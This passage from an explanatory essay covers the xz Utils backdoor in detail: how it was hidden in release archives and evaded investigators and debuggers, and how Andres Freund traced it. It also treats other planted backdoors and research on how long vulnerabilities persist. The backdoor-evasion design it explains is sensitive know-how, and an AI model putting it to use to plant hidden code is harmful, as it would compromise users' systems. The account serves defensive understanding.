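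The files were harmless until a line in a build script unpacked them. A build script is part of the instructions for turning source code into a working program. Jia Tan put this script only in the release archive, the bundle of files that a maintainer publishes with each new version, and not in the public repository, where people read and discuss changes. Debian, Fedora and other distributions (ready-to-install versions of Linux) built their copies of xz Utils from that archive. A mismatch between the archive and the repository wasn't suspicious in itself, because maintainers routinely add automatically generated scripts to an archive. Collin's account, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, confirms that the repository never held the code that activated the files.

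Freund (2024) published the unpacking commands in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. The extra line replaced certain bytes in the "corrupt" file and decompressed the result into a short script. That script discarded some blocks of the large file, replaced bytes in the rest and decompressed it into another script, which added ready-made machine code to liblzma, the library that other programs use to read xz files.

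The backdoor was installed and became active only under certain conditions. The third script went ahead only on Linux machines with the most common type of processor and the standard GNU tools, and only during the building of a package for a Debian-type or Red Hat-type system. Freund thought the last condition was probably there to frustrate investigators, since a programmer who simply compiled the code to see what it did would get a clean copy. When the finished program ran, it had to be the login server, in its usual location and with the settings it would have when started automatically. The backdoor also stayed inactive if it detected some common debugging tools.

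Reproducible builds let people check a package by rebuilding it independently and comparing the results. This check would not have exposed the backdoor if both builds started from the same archive. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra line, but alongside many legitimate differences.

### From a compression library to the login service

The target was OpenSSH, which handles remote logins on many servers. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions modify its server program, sshd, to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. The modified sshd loads the library libsystemd, which loaded liblzma. This put compression code in the same memory as the code that decides who may log in. Arch Linux and Gentoo didn't make this modification, so the backdoor could not reach their login servers.

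Once loaded, the backdoor worked like this:

1. As sshd starts, liblzma runs the small piece of code that chooses between versions of a function. The backdoor has replaced this code with its own.
2. At this moment, the table that tells sshd where to find its functions is still open to changes. A little later it becomes read-only.
3. The backdoor finds the entry for a function that checks the digital signatures of people logging in, and redirects it to the backdoor's code.
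4. When someone tries to log in with a key, the backdoor examines the key. If it contains a command from the holder of the attacker's private key, the backdoor runs the command. Otherwise the normal check goes ahead.

This trigger is so hard to hit because it requires the attacker's private key. A tester could find the dishonest programmer's 9999 at the cash machine by trying every PIN, but nobody could realistically guess the key. For anyone without it, a backdoored server accepted and refused logins correctly. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) notes that no one has seen a command that the attacker sent, so we don't know what the attacker planned to do with the backdoor.

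As with Log4Shell, each link in the chain had a sensible purpose, and someone who read all of OpenSSH's source code would have found nothing wrong. But the xz attacker planned the combination, whereas nobody planned the one that created Log4Shell in 2013.

### Five weeks of near misses

Soon after the release of version 5.6.0, some users saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that reports improper use of memory in a running program. The errors occurred because the backdoor's code did not match how certain programs arranged their memory.

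| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Jia Tan releases version 5.6.0 |
| 26 February | Debian adds it to "unstable", the edition where its developers try out new software |
| 29 February | A programmer proposes that libsystemd stop loading liblzma |
| 4 March | Valgrind errors appear on Red Hat's distributions, at the backdoor's entry point |
| 5 March | The systemd developers accept the proposal |
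| 8 March | Jia Tan publishes a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors |
| 9 March | Jia Tan replaces the two test files, which really does fix the errors, and releases version 5.6.1 |
| 27 March | Debian adopts 5.6.1 |
| 28 March | Freund reports the backdoor privately |
| 29 March | Freund tells the public |

The systemd proposal came from someone who was removing unnecessary dependencies and apparently didn't know about the backdoor. It would have removed the link between sshd and liblzma in future versions. Cox cites security researcher Kevin Beaumont's suggestion that the attacker knew the change was coming and rushed because of it. That might explain the mistakes in 5.6.0, but it is speculation.

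The Valgrind errors brought other people much closer to the backdoor. Fedora's *xz-5.6.0-3.fc41* (2024) records that on 4 March, Richard Jones, who packaged xz Utils for Fedora, switched off ifunc to work around a bug. The dates suggest that this was the Valgrind bug. Since the backdoor needed ifunc, the workaround probably disabled it too. So 24 days before Freund's report, a competent programmer had an error message from the backdoor's own entry point and responded sensibly by turning off the feature that caused it. Jia Tan had been emailing him since late February to get the new version into Fedora, and offered the other programmers a plausible explanation for the errors. When replacing the test files, Jia Tan claimed in the commit message that the old files' random contents had been generated locally and that the new files would be easier to reproduce.

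### How Freund traced it

The same day, Freund explained in a comment on LWN, a Linux news site, that he had been measuring small differences in the speed of PostgreSQL, a free database, and wanted his computer otherwise idle (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*). He saw that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that were failing immediately because the usernames were wrong. Many later accounts incorrectly say he noticed that his own logins had become slow.

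He ran a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. The program was spending much of its time in liblzma, in code that the profiler couldn't match to a named function. He then remembered that his automatic tests of PostgreSQL had produced an odd Valgrind warning a few weeks earlier, after some software updates.

In his post of 29 March, he reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was installed and 0.807 seconds afterwards. The slowdown disappeared when he started sshd by hand, and he worked out which settings made it come back. In one test on an old machine, sshd took about half a second to print its help text when the backdoor was active, but about a hundredth of a second when he defined a setting that kept the backdoor from activating.

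Now that he could switch the backdoor on and off, Freund recorded the processor's path through the program in each state and looked for where the two paths diverged. This led him to the code that searched memory for the functions it would replace. That search was also the slow part. At first he suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz Utils. Then he found the extra line in the project's own release archives and the disguised files in its repository. He thought the person who had committed them was most likely directly involved, because that person had spent weeks discussing "fixes" for the resulting errors.

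Freund wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer (someone who works out what compiled code does without its source), and he left some of that work to others. Florian Weimer extracted the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to detect vulnerable machines.

### Five weeks or two and a half years

Freund reported the backdoor on 28 March, 33 days after the release of 5.6.0 on 24 February. That is much faster than the two years it took to find Heartbleed or the eight for Log4Shell. Measured from Jia Tan's first patch, the delay was about two years and five months.

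The longer figure measures how long a malicious contributor went unnoticed, and better code review could have done little to shorten it. A perfect reviewer in 2022 would have approved Jia Tan's patches, because nothing was wrong with them. Someone could have caught Jia Tan at that stage only by doubting the person, perhaps after noticing that the people demanding a new maintainer had no history elsewhere.

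One early change may be an exception. In November 2021, the same account changed libarchive, another compression project, to print text with a less secure function. The project accepted the change, and nobody publicly questioned it until the xz backdoor became public. Lins and colleagues are unsure whether the change was related to the backdoor. If it was deliberate, it stayed hidden for more than two years, far longer than the much more elaborate backdoor in xz Utils.

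### Was the discovery luck?

Freund wrote that finding the backdoor "Really required a lot of coincidences." He was replying to another LWN reader who thought everyone had been very lucky, and Przymus and Durieux also call the discovery lucky. In a PostgreSQL email thread, *Security lessons from liblzma* (2024), one developer joked that the attackers had made a strategic mistake by making PostgreSQL slightly slower. The backdoor actually slowed logins, but the delay was still a mistake, because the backdoor did not need half a second to do its work. If its search through memory had taken a few thousandths of a second, Freund would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

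Others object that this undersells Freund. The hosts of the podcast Oxide and Friends credit his habit of digging into details. Many people would have restarted sshd or put up with the delay. Defenders of open source can add that he was able to investigate xz Utils and OpenSSH without working on either or asking anyone's permission. He could compare the archive with the repository, look up who had added the test files and read that person's messages about the errors. With a closed program, he could still have measured the delay and examined the compiled code, but he might have had to report the problem to the manufacturer, whose staff in this case would have included Jia Tan, and wait for an answer.

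These arguments mostly concern different steps. The symptom was accidental, but tracing it took skill and access to the source. Freund's early clues all came from running the software, and the public code became useful only after he knew roughly where to look.

It is hard to say whether someone else would have found the backdoor before it spread widely. Within ten days of its release, it had caused problems for several groups of people. But the group closest to finding it had settled for a workaround, and version 5.6.1 removed the Valgrind errors, leaving slow logins as the main visible symptom. Time was also short. On 28 March, the day of Freund's report, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1, and in late April Ubuntu was due to release a version that it would support for several years. We can't infer from one discovery how likely another was, but it seems unwise to rely on the next attacker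 also writing slow code. Freund may have thought so too. A reply that appears to be his, in a Mastodon thread he started as AndresFreundTec, predicts more such attacks and more success for some of them.

### What remained afterwards

Debian returned to an older version on the day of the report. Collin reviewed almost three years of changes and published a clean release at the end of May 2024. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers during the last stage of the attack and 322 people who took part in the project after the attack was discovered, only five of whom had taken part before. To the best of their knowledge, nobody ever used the backdoor.

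Copies of the backdoor survived for much longer. Programmers often distribute software as container images, packaged copies of a small system that other people can run or build upon. In August 2025, *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, reported that 12 Debian images containing the backdoor were still available on Docker Hub, the largest public collection. Binarly then searched for images built on those 12 and found more than 35 affected images in total. This total is a minimum because the company checked only a small part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories, searched only for images based on Debian, and went only one layer beyond the original 12.

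Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the images, but the maintainers left them in place, saying that users should choose up-to-date ones. The danger is limited, as Binarly accepts, because an attacker would need the private key and a reachable container running a login server. Still, by then anyone could recognise this backdoor with free detection tools.

### Other backdoors, and the ones nobody knows about

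Other planted flaws were found in different ways. In November 2003, someone broke into a server that held a secondary copy of the Linux source code and added two lines to it. The lines appeared to check for an invalid combination of options and for whether the user was the administrator. But the second check had one equals sign where a comparison needs two, so it made the user the administrator. This could easily have passed for a mistake. The developers caught it quickly because the change had no matching record in the main copy, so they knew it was illegitimate before they understood what it did.

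The network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced in December 2015 that an internal review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software in some of its firewalls. One piece accepted a master password that looked like a leftover debugging message. Another relied on a changed constant in the random-number generator and let anyone who knew the right secret decrypt private traffic. This second backdoor had been in Juniper's products since 2012. It worked for about three years without causing slow logins or memory errors that could have exposed it, and people eventually found it by reading the code. ScreenOS was closed software, so only Juniper's staff could easily do that.

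SolarWinds, an American software company, distributed a backdoor to thousands of customers in updates from March 2020. As with xz Utils, the attackers inserted it during the build, so it was absent from the source code that the company's developers worked on. The security firm FireEye discovered it that December while investigating a break-in to its own systems. The attackers had made discovery more likely by using the backdoor against a company that specialised in finding attackers.

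Each of these backdoors was discovered through a slow program, a mismatch between two copies, a review, or a careless choice of victim. Backdoors whose attackers made such mistakes are therefore over-represented among the known ones. As an invented example, suppose attackers plant 50 clumsy backdoors and 50 careful ones, and people discover 40 of the clumsy ones but only 5 of the careful ones. Then 40 of the 45 known backdoors, or 89 percent, are clumsy, although only half of all the backdoors are. The Juniper case shows that people sometimes find careful backdoors, but not how often.

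Some backdoors may also be on record as ordinary bugs. In late February 2024, Jia Tan changed the test that decides whether xz Utils can use Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The change contained a full stop that was very hard to see (Huene and Rehwinkel, 2024). It made the test always fail, so Landlock stayed off. People recognised this as sabotage because they already knew who had written it. A programmer who found the same full stop in a project that was not under suspicion would have deleted it and recorded it as a typing mistake.

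Huene wondered how often "we haven't been so lucky". The known cases are compatible with almost any answer, including never, so none of this shows that there are many undiscovered backdoors.

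## Measurements of how long vulnerabilities stay in code

To judge whether it was surprising that Heartbleed lasted two years, we need to know how long OpenSSL's other flaws lasted. Several research groups have measured this for OpenSSL and hundreds of other projects. Most start from the fixes, which developers record, and trace the code's history back to the changes that introduced the flaws.

### Working back from the fix

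A version control system can show who last changed each line of a program and when. Suppose developers fix a flaw in 2018 by altering three lines that were last changed in 2010, 2013 and 2016. Any of those changes might have introduced the flaw.

Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, always chose the latest date, which gives a cautious minimum. In the example they would choose 2016 and get a lifetime of two years. They studied 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, and even by this measure a third of the vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years. The oldest, in the login system Kerberos, had lasted over 21 years. Some of the minimums are far too low. In 6.5 percent of cases the flaw seemed to be less than ten days old, and when Li and Paxson checked these, they found that somebody had recently edited the same lines for another reason. The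 method also cannot date a flaw whose fix only adds lines, as the fix for a missing check might, and nearly 23 percent of the fixes were of this kind.

Alexopoulos and colleagues instead averaged the possible dates, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more of the lines. In the example, their method would give a date of 2013 and a lifetime of five years. They also looked at the lines around any newly added code, so they could date many of the flaws that Li and Paxson had to leave out.

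They tested both methods on 1,171 vulnerabilities in Linux, the Chromium browser and the Apache web server, for which developers or other researchers had already identified the changes that introduced the flaws. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's method underestimated this by 347 days on average, and the new one overestimated it by 117 days. The new estimate is close to useless for a single flaw, because the errors have a standard deviation of more than 900 days. But some errors are too high and others too low, so they mostly cancel out in a large group. The researchers put the margin of error at about 395 days for an average over 20 flaws and 176 days for an average over 100.

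They then collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 well-known C or C++ projects, using the true dates where they had them and estimates elsewhere. That is about half of the vulnerabilities on record for those projects, because they couldn't link the rest to a particular fix. The method gave no lifetime for 478 of the 5,914, in some cases because the fix didn't change any C or C++ code.

### Four years on average, seven for OpenSSL

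The average lifetime was 1,501 days (4.1 years), and the median was 1,078 days, so half of the flaws lasted less than about three years. Lifetimes differed greatly between projects. The next part explains the formula used for the last two columns of this table.

| Project | Average (days) | Median (days) | Median the formula predicts | Share lasting ten years, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
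| Chromium | 758 | 585 | 525 | 1% |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 | 928 | 7% |
| Linux | 1,733 | 1,364 | 1,201 | 12% |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 2,509 | 1,804 | 25% |
| Tcpdump (records network traffic) | 3,169 | 3,236 | 2,196 | 32% |
| All 11 projects | 1,501 | 1,078 | 1,041 | 9% |

By this measure, people found Heartbleed quickly. It stayed in the code for a little over two years, while half of OpenSSL's known vulnerabilities stayed for almost seven. This supports Marquess, who was puzzled that such things didn't happen more often.

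OpenSSL's figure is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers had no true dates for OpenSSL to test their method against. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, measured a slightly different interval, from the release of the first affected version to the release of the corrected one. The median was 4.18 years for 201 vulnerabilities in three encryption libraries, and 4.14 years for OpenSSL alone. OpenSSL's major versions come two or three years apart, so a flaw can be in the code for a long time before any release contains it. That probably explains some of the gap between 4.1 and 6.9 years, but perhaps not all of it. Heartbleed was fixed faster than is typical by either measure.

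Blessing and colleagues also counted the known vulnerabilities that each major version of OpenSSL introduced. Version 1.0.1, the one with Heartbleed, introduced 33, or nearly two per thousand lines of added code. The three other versions they examined had lower rates. The researchers suggest that the difference may be partly because more people were looking for vulnerabilities after Heartbleed.

Counts of reported vulnerabilities are a poor guide to how many flaws a program has, because they depend heavily on how closely people look and how well they keep records. After Heartbleed, another group of programmers made their own version of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL, and deleted about a fifth of the code. Blessing and colleagues looked at 59 vulnerabilities that had been in OpenSSL before the split and found that 44 also affected LibreSSL. Yet the public catalogue lists only six for LibreSSL from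 2010 to 2020. Differences in reporting affect lifetimes less, since a project that reports half as many flaws may still report typical ones, though a project that reports only its worst flaws might not.

An older, smaller study by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter had a similar result. They traced vulnerabilities by hand in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. In 2006, they found that the median lifetime was at least 2.6 years, as Li and Paxson report.

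### A constant chance of being fixed

When Alexopoulos and colleagues plotted how many flaws had lasted how long, the result closely followed an exponential curve, the same curve that describes radioactive decay. If the average lifetime is *m*, the share of flaws that last longer than a time *t* is

share lasting longer than *t* = e^(−*t*/*m*)

Ten years is about 3,650 days. With the overall average of 1,501 days, *t*/*m* is 2.43 and the share is about 9 percent. With OpenSSL's average of 2,602 days, *t*/*m* is 1.40 and the share is about 25 percent. Both percentages cover only the flaws that somebody eventually fixes.

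On an exponential curve, a flaw that has survived nine years is as likely to disappear in its tenth as a new one is in its first. At the overall average, about 22 percent of the remaining flaws disappear each year. The researchers conclude that the flaws in a project are about equally hard to find and that people come across them in random order. If old flaws had survived because they were especially well hidden, the yearly percentage should fall as the easy ones ran out.

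The fit is excellent up to about 4,200 days, which covers 94 percent of the flaws, and good up to about 5,000. The formula is hardly needed to estimate how many flaws last ten years, because the data show that 10 percent lasted longer than 3,520 days, or about 9.6 years. Beyond about 6,000 days, the data contain fewer flaws than the curve predicts, because much of the code isn't that old. So the formula shouldn't be used for flaws that lasted twenty years, like the one in Netfilter.

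The exponential curve also fits individual projects less well than the pooled data. On an exponential curve the median is 69 percent of the average, but across all 11 projects it ranges from 77 percent in Chromium to 102 percent in Tcpdump. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider the fit adequate for single projects, especially those with plenty of data, and for Chromium that seems fair. For OpenSSL, however, the formula predicts a median of 1,804 days when the real one is 2,509, so the 25 percent is only a rough guess. The pooled data may fit the curve well partly because they mix fast and slow projects. If so, the argument that all flaws are equally hard to find is weaker than the fit suggests.

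### The flaws that are missing from the averages

All of these studies begin with a fix, so they leave out flaws that nobody has found. For example, suppose that programmers introduce ten flaws into a program in 2016, and that people will find them after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 14, 20 and 30 years. The average time to discovery is 8.6 years, but a researcher who collects the fixes in 2026 sees only the first seven flaws, which average 3.1 years.

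Statisticians call this truncation, because the long lifetimes are cut off and nothing in the data shows that they exist. It is a form of survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by only the members that passed some filter. Here the filter is discovery, so flaws look shorter-lived than they are. Nobody knows how much shorter, because that depends on the flaws that are still hidden. If the last flaw in the example took 100 years to find, the researcher in 2026 would still get 3.1.

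The catalogue is also missing the very shortest lifetimes, because programmers catch many mistakes before release and these rarely get an entry. This creates a smaller bias in the opposite direction. The missing long lifetimes matter more to anyone worried about flaws that are still in place.

Truncation can also make lifetimes appear to rise over time. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of the flaws fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days a year. The rise was clear in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server, while Firefox and three other projects showed no particular trend. Suppose that the imaginary programmers introduce the same set of ten flaws every year. In the program's third year, no flaw is more than three years old, and the average lifetime of the flaws fixed that year is 1.8 years. In its twentieth year, the average is 6.2 years, even though nobody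 has become slower at finding flaws.

The researchers think it more likely that developers are still adding flaws about as fast as before, or faster, than that they now introduce fewer flaws than they fix and are working through a backlog of old ones. They reasoned that working through a backlog would have changed the shape of the curve, with fewer young flaws among those fixed, but the curve kept its shape and only stretched.

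One hopeful finding was that vulnerabilities were younger on average than the code around them, and that in Chromium the gap was growing. This could mean that the oldest code has matured and few vulnerabilities remain in it, or that people have stopped looking there. The researchers doubt the second explanation because they don't think people search old code very differently from even older code. But data on fixes alone can't show which explanation is right, because code that nobody examines gets no fixes even if it has flaws.

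### Linux bugs of every kind

*Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, January 2026) uses a much larger collection of bugs. Linux programmers who fix a bug often add a line to their description of the change, beginning with "Fixes:", that identifies the earlier change that caused the bug. Qu extracted 125,183 of these pairs, so he didn't have to estimate when bugs were introduced from the ages of lines of code. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, and 4.2 percent lasted ten years or more.

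That average is less than half of the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for Linux vulnerabilities, but Qu counted bugs of all kinds, and only 158 of the records include a number from the vulnerability catalogue. Ordinary bugs often crash a machine or break a feature, so people tend to notice them sooner.

The longest-lived bug, in a tool for configuring network cards, lasted 20.7 years. That is almost exactly the length of the record, which starts in April 2005, when the Linux developers moved to their present version control system. Any bug already in the code at that point is dated to the first day of the record, so this one may well be older. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded such bugs from their test data for this reason.

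Another of the bugs, a different Netfilter flaw from the one Jérémy Jean found, dates from August 2006. A programmer fixing a fault that could make part of Netfilter freeze left out a check. Without it, Linux sometimes counted the same item twice and then never released the memory the item occupied. The programmer who fixed this in August 2025 could trigger it by repeating one particular test for about 20 minutes. Apparently nobody had done that in the previous 19 years, or at least nobody had traced the result to its cause.

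Qu also reports that people are finding bugs much faster than they used to:

| Year the bug entered Linux | Average lifetime (years) | Bugs in the data | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 | 1,033 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.9 | 3,991 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1.7 | 11,334 | 54% |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 11,090 | 69% |

Qu warns that the average lifetimes are misleading, because a bug introduced in 2022 can't yet have lasted ten years, but treats the last column as a fair comparison and calls the rise from 0 to 69 percent real progress.

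The 0 percent figure for 2010 can't be right. Thousands of people were working on Linux that year, and they surely fixed some of its new bugs by the end of 2011. If bugs lasted as long as the vulnerabilities in the other study, around 19 percent would have been fixed within a year, and bugs in general are fixed faster than vulnerabilities. A likely explanation is that few programmers wrote "Fixes:" lines at the time. If the practice spread only some years later, a 2010 bug fixed in 2011 would be missing from Qu's data, which would include only the 2010 bugs that lasted until the practice became common. That alone would produce 0 percent and a very long average. The data also include eleven times as many bugs from 2018 as from 2010, and programmers can hardly have introduced that many more. Even over the whole period, only about 28 percent of the changes that mention a fix have a proper "Fixes:"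 line.

The later figures should suffer less from this, but they are percentages of the bugs found so far, which can make people seem to be finding bugs faster when they aren't. Suppose that people always find half of a year's new bugs within one year, 70 percent within four and 85 percent within eight. By January 2026, they would have found 85 of 100 bugs from the start of 2018 and 70 of 100 from the start of 2022. In each group, they would have found 50 within a year, which is 59 percent of the bugs found from 2018 and 71 percent of those found from 2022. The figure rises by 12 points although nothing has improved, and Qu's rose by 15 between the same two years.

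Linux programmers may still have become faster at finding bugs. Qu points to better automatic testing and more reviewers, which probably helped somewhat. But the table can't show how much of the rise is real.

### Kinds of flaw, severity and fuzzing

Li and Paxson's figures suggest that some kinds of flaw are harder to find than others. The median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection flaws, which let a visitor enter database commands through a website's forms, and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

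Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that lifetimes differed between kinds of flaw when they pooled their projects, but within Linux, Chromium and Firefox individually, the differences between six broad kinds were small enough to be due to chance. The pooled result probably came from the mixture of projects. If a project that finds flaws slowly has mostly memory flaws and a faster one has mostly web flaws, memory flaws will seem harder to find even if each project takes equally long to find both kinds. Breaches of ordinary coding practice, such as dividing by zero, had the longest average lifetime in the pooled data but the shortest in Firefox.

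In Qu's data, however, some types of bug lasted longer than others, and a mixture of projects can't be the reason because all the data come from Linux. Race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two parts of a program happen to act in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average, while attempts to use an empty memory address lasted 2.2. Qu sorted the bugs by looking for keywords in the programmers' descriptions, which is a crude method. The difference could also come from mixing different parts of Linux. For example, bugs in the code for a type of network used in cars lasted 4.2 years on average, while bugs in one heavily tested part lasted 1.1.

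The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In the Linux data of Alexopoulos and colleagues, the group that includes race conditions also had the longest average lifetime, at 1,905 days, compared with 1,535 for the shortest-lived group. They had perhaps a hundredth as many Linux flaws as Qu had bugs, and a moderate difference is easy to miss in a sample that small. Race conditions probably last longer, but there is less reason to think that the kind of flaw matters much in general.

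Severity doesn't seem to affect how long a vulnerability lasts either. Li and Paxson compared each vulnerability's lifetime with its official severity score and found a correlation of −0.06, where 0 would mean no relationship. The worst flaws therefore don't seem to be found first, which would make sense if the damage an attacker could do has little to do with how easily a reader or tester can see the mistake.

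Fuzzing became common in open-source projects around 2016. Because fuzzers are best at finding memory flaws, Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux with those of all other flaws, and the two followed much the same trend. The researchers had expected lifetimes to rise at first, as fuzzers found old flaws, and then to drop as fuzzers caught new ones early, but they saw neither change.

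One possible reason is that fuzzing a large program is never finished. Among flaws with known dates, four of the five longest-lived were memory flaws in Linux, each around 13 years old. Two were in drivers for USB devices, and the same fuzzer found both. Researchers had reported a batch of USB flaws from fuzzing in 2017, and they found another batch when they resumed in 2019. A different team then built a fuzzer that imitated USB devices and found still more. Each new way of generating inputs reached code that the earlier ones hadn't, so earlier fuzzing was little evidence that no flaws remained.

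The other reason is that the catalogue is incomplete. By the time of the study, developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs that this fuzzer had found, but most never received an entry, often because the fix came before the next release. Fuzzing could therefore be preventing many long-lived vulnerabilities without changing the average lifetime of those on record.

### Flaws that somebody was keeping secret

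*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, avoids the worst of the truncation problem because it uses a list of flaws that the public didn't know about. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) from a private group they call BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and relied on zero-days, which BUSBY had mostly found itself and kept secret.

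Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each vulnerability, searching public databases, mailing lists and other websites to see whether anyone else had disclosed it. By 1 March 2016, 40 percent were public and 38 percent were still secret. Most of the rest either had an uncertain status or were no longer in current versions of the software, because developers had rewritten the code around them without noticing a security problem.

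To estimate how long vulnerabilities stay secret, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 that had a known date of discovery and were clearly either public or still secret in maintained software. Statisticians call the secret ones censored, because researchers know how long each has lasted so far but not how long it will last in total. Unlike flaws missing from the data, censored flaws still provide information. Suppose a private group had known about all ten of the earlier imaginary flaws since 2016. By 2026, seven have become public after a combined 22 years of secrecy, and the other three have stayed secret for ten years each. If the chance of disclosure is constant, the best estimate of the average time to disclosure is the total of 52 years divided by the seven disclosures, or 7.4 years. The true average was 8.6 years, and the seven public flaws alone gave 3.1.

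Ablon and Bogart estimated that the vulnerabilities had a life expectancy of 6.9 years, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter became public within about 1.5 years, and a quarter could be expected to stay secret for more than 9.5 years.

RAND's 6.9 years measures how long one skilled searcher, BUSBY, knows about a flaw before the public does. BUSBY may find a flaw years after a programmer introduced it, and the figure leaves out that earlier time. The median lifetime in OpenSSL also happens to be 6.9 years, but it is a different measurement.

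The study's other well-known figure is the rediscovery rate, the share of privately known vulnerabilities that someone else finds or discloses in a given time. Ablon explains in a talk, also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that at the end of each year the researchers counted how many of the vulnerabilities in BUSBY's stock had become public, removed them, and carried the rest into the next year. The median rate was 5.7 percent for one-year periods and 0.87 percent for 90-day periods. Treating all 14 years as a single period gave a rate of 40 percent.

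The two headline figures imply different rates of disclosure. If 5.7 percent of the flaws became public every year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years, whereas a life expectancy of 6.9 years implies a yearly rate of around 13 percent. Part of the difference arises because the 5.7 percent is a median. The rate varied a lot from year to year, and a few years with high rates hardly affect a median. The stock also seems to have included flaws that Ablon and Bogart left out of the life expectancy, such as 13 in products that nobody maintained any more, which outsiders had little reason to report. The 5.7 percent is better read as the rate in a typical quiet year than as a long-run average.

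### Objections to RAND's sample

The sample is small and comes from a single group, and Ablon says the results apply only to similar collections. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, adds that the study doesn't quite measure what people wanted to know in the debate over whether the US government should keep the vulnerabilities it finds or report them so that developers can fix them. The main fear was that Russia, China or criminals would find the same ones. Those rivals would also keep their discoveries secret, while RAND could only count flaws that became public. Clary thinks the true overlap could be smaller than RAND's figure if different countries' agencies search different software, or larger because the count leaves out rivals' secret discoveries.

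Some choices about the data raise or lower the estimated life expectancy. BUSBY had bought nine vulnerabilities from outsiders, seven of which became public, after less than a year and a half on average. Ablon and Bogart left these seven out because they didn't know when anyone had first found them, which lengthens the estimate a little. Counting a public flaw as secret because an analyst failed to find its disclosure in 45 minutes would also lengthen it. But BUSBY held back 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. Many of these were probably still secret, so including them might have made the estimate longer.

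The result didn't match the experience of everyone in the same business. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes a man named Brown, apparently from the exploit company Exodus, who said from experience, without giving data, that the average was closer to one year and the maximum was three. Exodus had also announced in 2016 that it would report the vulnerabilities in its customer feed to the manufacturers after 90 days, so the ones it held may not have had time to reach a greater age. But exploit sellers look for different things in different ways, so both figures could be right for the people who gave them.

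Ablon and Bogart give two possible explanations for a low rediscovery rate. Vulnerabilities may be so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, or each may be so hard to find that few people ever do. Both could be true. If vulnerabilities are that numerous, fixing any one of them would barely reduce the supply.

Several exploit developers said that their exploits usually stop working because someone rewrites the code, and less often because another researcher finds the flaw. In BUSBY's records, 21 of the 207 exploits had stopped working because of a rewrite. Programmers don't label such rewrites as security fixes, so studies that start from fixes will generally miss these flaws, along with any others that were introduced and removed without anyone noticing.

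As far as the analysts could tell when they finished, 66 of BUSBY's vulnerabilities were still secret and still present in software that its makers maintained. A study based on fixes could not have included any of them. RAND's data, like everyone else's, also left out flaws that nobody had found.

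## Theory: what testing and reading can rule out

Records of past flaws can't show how many are still hidden. Probability theory can put limits on what remains after a search that found nothing, but only under assumptions about how people searched. Those assumptions usually fail for planted flaws.

### Testing as sampling

Suppose that each test has a probability *p* of hitting a flaw's trigger, independently of the other tests. One test misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

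chance of discovery in *n* tests = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one input in 1,000 sets off the flaw, 1,000 tests have a 63 percent chance of finding it and 3,000 tests have a 95 percent chance.

Testers usually have the reverse problem, in which they have run *n* tests without finding anything and want to know how large *p* could still be. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. If *p* were larger than that, a clean run would have had less than a 5 percent chance. So after a million clean tests, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three inputs in a million trigger a failure the tests could detect.

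This limit is useful for accidental failures if users' inputs resemble the test inputs. It gives no protection against attackers, because they don't pick inputs at random. An attacker who knows the trigger can set off the flaw every time, however small *p* is.

A backdoor might respond only to one 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers, or about 18 billion billion. A tester who tried a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all, and would find the right one after about 290 years on average. A year of testing would have a 0.17 percent chance of finding it. After that year, the tester could correctly conclude that at most about one input in 10 quadrillion is dangerous, but an attacker who knows the number could still get in at the first attempt.

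A million machines would cut the average time from 290 years to under three hours, but an attacker can easily respond with a longer number. With a 128-bit number, the same million machines would need more than five quadrillion years.

These figures assume that a wrong guess reveals nothing about how close it was. A carelessly written program might compare the number one byte at a time and stop at the first mismatch. Each correct byte would then make the program run slightly further, and a fuzzer that records which code it reaches could find all eight bytes in at most 2,048 tries. A person reading the program could also copy the number from it. A careful attacker can prevent both with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The program stores only the function's output for the secret number and checks whether an input gives the same output. A reader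 can then see that the program is checking for a particular input but can't work out which one. The xz backdoor achieved much the same with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a private key can compute but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

### Why each further flaw costs more

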